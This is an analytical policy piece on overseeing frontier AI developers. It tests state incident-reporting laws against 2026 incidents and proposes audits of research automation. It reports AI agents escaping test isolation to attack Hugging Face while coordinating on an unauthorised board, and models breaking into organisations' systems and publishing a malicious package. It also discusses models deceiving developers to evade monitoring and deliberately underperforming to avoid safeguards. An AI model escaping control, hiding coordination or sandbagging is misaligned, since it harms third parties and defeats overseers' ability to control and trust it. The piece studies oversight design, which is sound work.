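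Speed is another advantage of the accord. OpenAI reached agreements with its four assessors seven weeks after the accord, while Illinois's first compulsory audits are more than a year away. OpenAI might have made some of those agreements anyway, given Sam Altman's earlier promise. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters the accord was "a start", and the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

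#### The case that it lacks enforcement

The accord does not define "robust" controls, so it gives no criteria for judging whether a developer has met that milestone. It also states no consequence for failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". A new developer that never signed would have no duties under it.

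Supporters have suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that publicly makes these promises and then breaks them. In principle it could, because it can act against deceptive business practices. But someone would have to discover the broken promise, and the accord does not give the FTC the auditors' reports. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

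The lack of rules could hurt companies too. The Cato Institute objects that the accord sets no limit on what the government may do to a developer it thinks has failed, and no rule on whether a good audit would protect the company. A president could then be lenient with one company and ban another's exports for the same conduct. A short statute could define the criteria, the penalty and the right to see the audit, while leaving the choice of controls to the developers.

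Congress did not seem close to passing such a law. Duball reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the solutions in an earlier congressional report obsolete. On 10 November, a Carnegie Endowment report still described the federal government as grappling with these questions. If the federal government sets equally strict rules for reporting incidents, California and New York could let developers follow those rules instead of the state ones. Illinois would do so only if the federal rules also required independent audits.

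### Testing the laws on the incidents of 2026

The three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four things:

- Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
- Harm from a catastrophic risk
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour

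In the summer of 2026, California's law and the European rules were in effect. New York's law was not yet in force, and the earliest start date in Illinois's law is January 2027.

#### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, and that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised.

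Such an event may not have been reportable in any of the three states, though most people would expect it to be. No one is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the first and third categories. The second requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

That leaves deception. The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls, but breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deceptive, and the state would have to show that their secret board was. OpenAI could also argue that the exception for tests applied, but this argument would be weak if the test was designed to bring out hacking and not deception of OpenAI. Finally, officials would have to decide whether an attack far below the $1 billion threshold showed a "materially increased" risk of one above it. The scale of the coordination suggests that it did, but the act does not explain how to judge this.

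If the breach was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August in California and 23 July in New York and Illinois. New York and Illinois count from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer that already had the decisive logs on 16 July might have had to report by 19 July.

The European code fits the case better because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have made the deadline 25 July. But the AI Act regulates models that developers place on the EU market, so OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not cover an unreleased model.

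Other laws may matter more than any of these. According to Duball, a class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of violating a California law against computer intrusion. He also cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier and been ignored. California requires large developers to share reports from the anonymous channel with directors every quarter, which should make such warnings less likely to be overlooked. This only helps if an employee uses the channel and believes that the danger is catastrophic or that the company has broken the act.

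#### Attacks through shared software

In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, in some cases as early as April. One model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later counted a fourth case.

These incidents were probably not reportable in the three states either. A model can attack a real target because someone set up its test badly, without deceiving its developer. An incident at RubyGems, the equivalent library for the Ruby language, would be reportable if it led to deaths, injuries or enormous damage, or if the model had deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

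#### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI reportedly told the Australian government on 10 September about access to the country's Medicare portal that had taken place in June, 72 to 101 days earlier. The 15-day and 72-hour limits run from the developer's discovery of an event, not from the event itself, so an outsider who knows only the dates of the access and the notice cannot tell whether the notice would have met them. If OpenAI discovered the access in June, even California's deadline would have passed by mid-July. If OpenAI discovered it on 8 September, the notice would have met every deadline in the table.

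The case also might not fit the definition, because access to a government health system could harm thousands of people's privacy without injuring anyone or destroying property. Even if it did, none of the state laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, except perhaps in an emergency that threatened lives. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the act does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", which could arguably include Australia.

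From 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first summary could report no incidents even though models from at least two companies broke into other organisations' computers during the year it covers. A reader might take that as good news, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with the leakage figures at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

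### "Trust but verify"

An expert group convened by California's governor used the phrase "trust but verify" in its June 2025 report on frontier AI. It recommended that companies disclose more about their risks and that independent assessors, whistleblowers and incident reports provide a check on those disclosures. SB 53 includes versions of most of these measures, but it does not require independent assessment.

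*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), uses its title phrase to describe SB 53. According to the report, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. Letting companies design their own practices and show evidence for them is effectively performance-based oversight, which is sensible for technology that changes this fast. But the report seems to overstate the power to verify that the act currently gives government bodies.

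| Developer's claim | What California can check | What it would need to check the rest |
|---|---|---|
| We have a framework and publish our changes | The website, against dated copies | Nothing more |
| We follow our framework | Reports on each model and tips from employees | Internal records |
| The risk from internal use is low | Each confidential summary, against earlier ones and public statements | The tests, the data and access to the model |
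| We have had no critical safety incidents | Reports from victims, employees and the public | Logs of what the models did |

Comparing a confidential summary with a public report can be worthwhile, as METR found with the two versions of Anthropic's risk report. Victims can also report incidents, since SB 53 lets anyone do so. Hugging Face, for example, knew about the attack on it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. If the attorney general sues, the state can demand evidence in court, but it first needs grounds to sue.

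California even depends on self-reports to determine which developers the act covers, because outsiders can only estimate how many operations a developer used to train a model. The act requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions each year, and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify who meets them.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call SB 53 a first step and want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also argue that the law will produce evidence for better policies later, which is probably the best defence of it. But the evidence will be poor if the most informative incidents fall outside the definition.

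The report also shows how few people work on these questions. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. That office will need more people like him, because a confidential summary is only useful if the official reading it can tell when something is missing.

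## Applying project monitoring to AI milestones

Several groups want stronger monitoring of AI developers than current laws provide, and many of their ideas resemble the tools governments already use on reactors and aircraft. The argument for borrowing those tools is that governments need to know when developers reach certain AI milestones, that developers' own reports are biased in predictable directions, that independent checks reduce that bias, and that governments could carry out such checks on AI. There are serious objections to each of these four claims.

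### The argument and its weak points

#### Governments need to know about certain milestones

The most important of these milestones concern research automation, because it could bring about other dangers sooner and leave people supervising less of the work. In its *Response to Request for Information* (March 2025), METR asked the US government to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research.

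A sceptic could reply that officials would not know how to act on the figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) asks what value of such a metric would indicate excessive risk, and points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels of its published metrics that would trigger limits. Anthropic does have a threshold for overall acceleration, but that is a different measure. The danger is also uncertain. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, thinks even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate.

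Officials need a series of past figures to choose a sensible threshold, and they can investigate an unexplained jump before anyone has agreed on one. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the rise in leakage was informative even though the readings were within the limit. Uncertainty about the danger is a reason to collect data, as long as collecting it takes fairly little effort.

#### Developers' reports are biased in predictable directions

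Developers want to impress investors and reassure regulators, so an official who sees a single number may not know whether it is too high or too low. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, doubt that the problem is large, arguing that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because their reports leave a written record that regulators can use if the claims turn out to be false.

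Leaving a written record did not stop SCANA's executives from misreporting progress. An official can fix the measure in advance and ask for whatever figure the developer gives its investors, without having to guess which way the developer's reports are biased.

#### Independent checks reduce the bias

The best evidence for this step comes from the Gujarat experiment, but the auditors there were measuring pollution. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Two honest examiners could therefore study the same company and disagree about whether this process had begun.

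The parts of the claim are easier to check because computing jobs, code reviews and human interventions all leave logs that a second person can recount. Checks can also help with the harder question. METR, for example, corrected Anthropic's published estimate of its own acceleration, though that is only one case.

#### Governments could carry out the checks

Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no technology for verifying how others use AI chips is mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on such technology. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that there is no healthy market of private verifiers.

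However, verification technology is mainly for countries that do not trust each other. A government can pass a law requiring companies on its own territory to hand over their records. The United States also has only about five frontier developers, so Khan thinks government staff could do the assessments themselves.

The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. If all of them monitored milestones, there would be about 37 per developer, but some would do other work. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had slightly more than 37 people. Its record is not reassuring, but it had to supervise far more people.

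### Where the comparison with public projects fails

Frontier AI research usually lacks the contract and baseline that most public projects have. Nobody can calculate earned value when the developer never agreed a budget for each task, and the government has no payment to withhold. Requiring developers to file their definitions and forecasts in advance would partly make up for this. The Institute for Progress also wants the centre to sign contracts with developers for safety research and better monitoring, which would give the centre a little of the leverage a buyer has.

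The most awkward difference is that an AI capability can be both the goal and the hazard. Removing a glovebox at Hanford advanced the project and made the site safer, whereas a developer that automates its research has succeeded but may have put everyone else in more danger. A standard strict enough to stop developers from claiming success too early is therefore too strict to serve as a warning.

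AI can also change a lot between reports. Anthropic's automation index rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. At that average pace, a three-month-old figure would be about 12 points too low.

Evidence about AI research may also help rivals, which was less of a worry with gloveboxes. Charnock and colleagues warn that figures on how a developer divides its computing power could reveal its strategy. Competitors might feel pressure to follow if the figures showed a large shift towards internal research. They suggest publishing high-level summaries and giving regulators the details in confidence. This protects the developer, but officials have to find any mistakes without help from outside experts.

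Few officials are qualified to do that. Khan observes that expertise in evaluating frontier models barely exists outside frontier developers, so the government would have to hire from the companies it examines. A House draft from June would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Even with that money, the centre would be competing for staff with companies that offer some of the best-paid jobs in the world.

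### Quarterly reports and four-day notices

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a detailed reporting scheme for research automation. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The scheme copies SEC reporting for US public companies. Developers would file a full report every quarter and a prompt notice of any important change in between.

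The quarterly report would centre on numbers that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a human examined. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work AI had done, but only as a supplement, because people judge their own productivity badly. Developers would also report whether supervisors can still step in before AI output enters other work, and whether there is too much output for them to assess properly.

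Developers would have four business days to report a material change in automation. The blueprint counts from the discovery of the change in one place and from the change itself in another, and it does not define "material". If the period starts at discovery, developers would have an incentive not to look for changes, although the quarterly reports would limit how long they could avoid doing so.

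Most of each filing would be confidential, with public summaries only on safety and oversight. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the proposal in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would penalise knowingly false statements and failures to keep records. It would protect developers that correct their own errors in good faith, and would never penalise a developer just for making a truthful disclosure. Pilots who report their mistakes have similar protection. But a truthful report could still lead to stricter reporting duties or show that a developer had broken its own framework, so developers would still have some reason to lie.

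Government staff would do all the examinations at first. If enough competent private verifiers emerge, each developer would eventually have two for each type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, much like the central fund in Gujarat. A marked difference between the two verifiers' findings would prompt a review.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) does not think voluntary audits are enough. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the group and its allies wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

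### Which measures to disclose

The Institute for Progress wants a lighter law. It lists five categories of information that would help officials and the public:

- General AI capabilities and the science behind them
- AI's ability to do research tasks
- How far each company has automated its own research
- How each company manages the risks of automation, and any incidents
- The documents that describe how a company's models should behave

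It urges developers to publish information in all five categories, but it would make only the last two compulsory, along with protection for whistleblowers. Disclosure in the third category would remain voluntary, although developers probably have the most reason to present that information selectively. A short confidential filing on automation would fill this gap without revealing much to rivals.

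The institute's proposal relies more on capable people in government. It wants the centre to place staff inside the companies and to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. Those staff could learn of a change before anyone reports it in writing.

Charnock and colleagues focus on the models that developers use internally for sensitive work, such as research and training new models. They propose a report every 90 days or whenever that use changes significantly, whichever comes first. From a list of 15 questions, they would give priority to four:

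- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most useful to an auditor because its answer is a number the auditor can check against records, while a developer could answer the others with general reassurances.

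*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than staff. That share should rise as AI takes over researchers' work, but it would also rise if a developer simply bought more chips. Time records would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The same paper proposes testing whether the developer's normal monitoring catches an AI system that has been told to sabotage experiments. It also suggests studying past defects and how much human review they had received. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that studying defects produces lagging indicators, which would reveal weak oversight only after something had gone wrong. The sabotage test can find the weakness earlier.

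### Bills in Congress

Two bills deal mainly with reporting. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous discoveries, including evidence that a model can speed up AI development on its own. They could file an initial report and complete it later, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask developers how much AI development happens without human review and how they calculated that figure. But MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reported that federal testing would remain voluntary, so a developer that wanted to withhold information could decline to take part.

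Three broader proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them in December:

| Proposal | Who examines the developer | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | Blocking dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
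| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Approving each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Enforcing safety standards, limiting how fast capabilities grow and requiring human oversight |

The SAFE AI Act addresses research automation most directly, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The Institute for Progress cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold during the delay. Anthropic's June essay put the doubling time at roughly four months, which would mean more than twentyfold growth. The government's emergency powers to halt development would start almost immediately, but it would have to use them without the regular reports that might show when they were needed.

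Some audits will start sooner. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so the auditors will be in place before Congress decides what they should check.

### Who defines the terms and controls the regulator

OpenAI proposed in June that the centre work with developers to create measures of recursive self-improvement (RSI), using figures the developers supply. Khan objected that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". A developer that had helped write an easy test could pass it without falsifying its results.

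Leaving developers out is impractical because they have most of the expertise. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the government. That could take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. It would be quicker to start with quantities that already have units, such as computing hours, and add a measure of self-improvement later.

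A regulator could also come to serve the companies it regulates. Officials hired from developers may hope to return to them, and compulsory audits may be a bigger burden for a new company than for OpenAI. When President Trump dismissed calls for regulation in September, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Those leaders may seek regulation because they expect to cope with it better than their smaller rivals would.

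An overloaded regulator could be as lenient as a captured one. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if the centre did not finish testing it in time. Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead, so that an untested model would not automatically reach the market because the centre was short of staff.

The opposite danger is that a government might use its powers against companies it dislikes. The Institute for Progress opposes any new regulator that is likely to be misused like this or to concentrate power in a few companies. But doing without a formal regulator does not prevent arbitrary decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Trump administration already regularly uses unspecified criteria to block releases of frontier models. Under the group's blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend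 it, and the scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. If the group has described the present arrangement correctly, written criteria and a judge would protect developers better.

### A developer reports an "automated AI researcher"

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue announces that it has built an automated AI researcher. The table lists rules that the regulator would have published before the announcement. The rules are invented, but they combine ideas from the proposals with methods that have worked elsewhere.

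| Part of the design | Rule |
|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | The system succeeds in at least 70 of 100 research projects. Each would take a skilled person two weeks or more, and starts from a one-page prompt with no further human help. Reviewers must be able to reproduce the result. |
| Indicators | Each quarter, the developer reports the share of research computing that goes to autonomous work, the share of training changes that an expert reviewed, and human interventions per project. |
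| Raw records | The developer keeps prompts, AI agents' logs, human edits, review times and computing logs for three years, including for failed and abandoned projects. |
| Independent estimate | Government evaluators pick 100 eligible projects at random from the computing logs and judge them before seeing the developer's success rate. |
| Back-check | A second organisation judges 20 of the 100 again. |
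| Trigger for action | If at least 30 of the 100 succeed, an expert must review every change the system makes to training or monitoring until outsiders have tested the safeguards. |
| Penalty | A knowingly false report costs up to 3 percent of annual revenue, and the executive who signed it is personally liable. |

The test has two pass marks because the capability is both a goal and a hazard. The developer needs 70 successes to claim the milestone, but 30 are enough to trigger the safeguards. Doubtful results count as failures for the milestone and as successes for the safeguards, so the developer cannot benefit from ambiguity.

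The evaluators pick projects from the computing logs because a developer could leave embarrassing projects off a list. Hiding the computing power those projects used would be harder, since the evaluators can compare the logs with electricity bills and cloud invoices. The developer would also have four business days to report a rise of five percentage points in the share of computing that goes to autonomous work, so that the evaluators learn of changes between quarters.

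If judging one project takes two days, the estimate and the back-check together take 240 days of work a quarter. That requires about four full-time people per developer, or 20 for five developers.

A sample of 100 will sometimes give the wrong result. A system with a true success rate of 25 percent would reach 30 successes in about 15 percent of samples. One with a true rate of 45 percent would fall short of 30 in only about one sample in a thousand. This is a good balance if the trigger only requires more review, but a poor one if it shuts the company down.

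In each of the following cases, the system's true success rate is 45 percent and the evaluators find 45 successes in their sample.

#### An overstated report

Shortly before selling shares, the developer reports a success rate of 75 percent, which it got by leaving out abandoned projects. A true rate of 75 percent would almost never produce only 45 successes in 100, so the regulator announces that the developer has not met the milestone. The safeguards still apply, because 45 is well above 30.

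The fine depends on whether anyone knew the figure was false, and messages about which projects to drop would be good evidence that someone did. The maximum fine is $600 million. If the regulator has a 90 percent chance of detecting and proving a lie, the expected fine is $540 million. That is enough to deter a lie worth $200 million but not one worth $1 billion, and a lie could easily be worth that much before a large share sale. The regulator can reduce the gain by publishing its own estimate before the sale. The executive who signs has more to fear than the shareholders.

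#### An understated report

Now suppose the developer wants to avoid the safeguards, so it reports a success rate of 20 percent. It classifies most successes as human work because its staff clicked "approve" at every stage of a project. The evaluators see in the logs that the approvals took a few seconds each and changed nothing, so they count those projects as autonomous, and the safeguards apply.

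This lie is harder to prove, because the developer can say that it interpreted "human help" differently. If avoiding the safeguards was worth $300 million and the chance of proving the lie was 60 percent, the expected fine would be $360 million, only just enough to deter the lie. The rule should therefore state in advance that an approval counts as help only if it changed the work.

A model might also underperform deliberately to avoid the safeguards. Sampling real projects is more likely to reveal this than a special test, because the developer wants those projects to succeed and so has its own reason to investigate failures.

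#### An honest mistake

In the last case, a software error counts repeated runs of the same project as separate successes, so the developer reports 60 percent. Two weeks later, its staff find the error and file a correction to 45 percent. The developer pays no fine, but it has to fix the software and recalculate its earlier reports. The safeguards apply before and after the correction because the system is equally capable whether the developer lied or miscounted.

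If the evaluators found the error first, they would check whether anyone at the company had known about it and whether any earlier errors had made the company look better or worse. Honest errors should sometimes make a company look worse, so a series of errors that all made it look better would justify larger samples, even without proof that anyone had lied.
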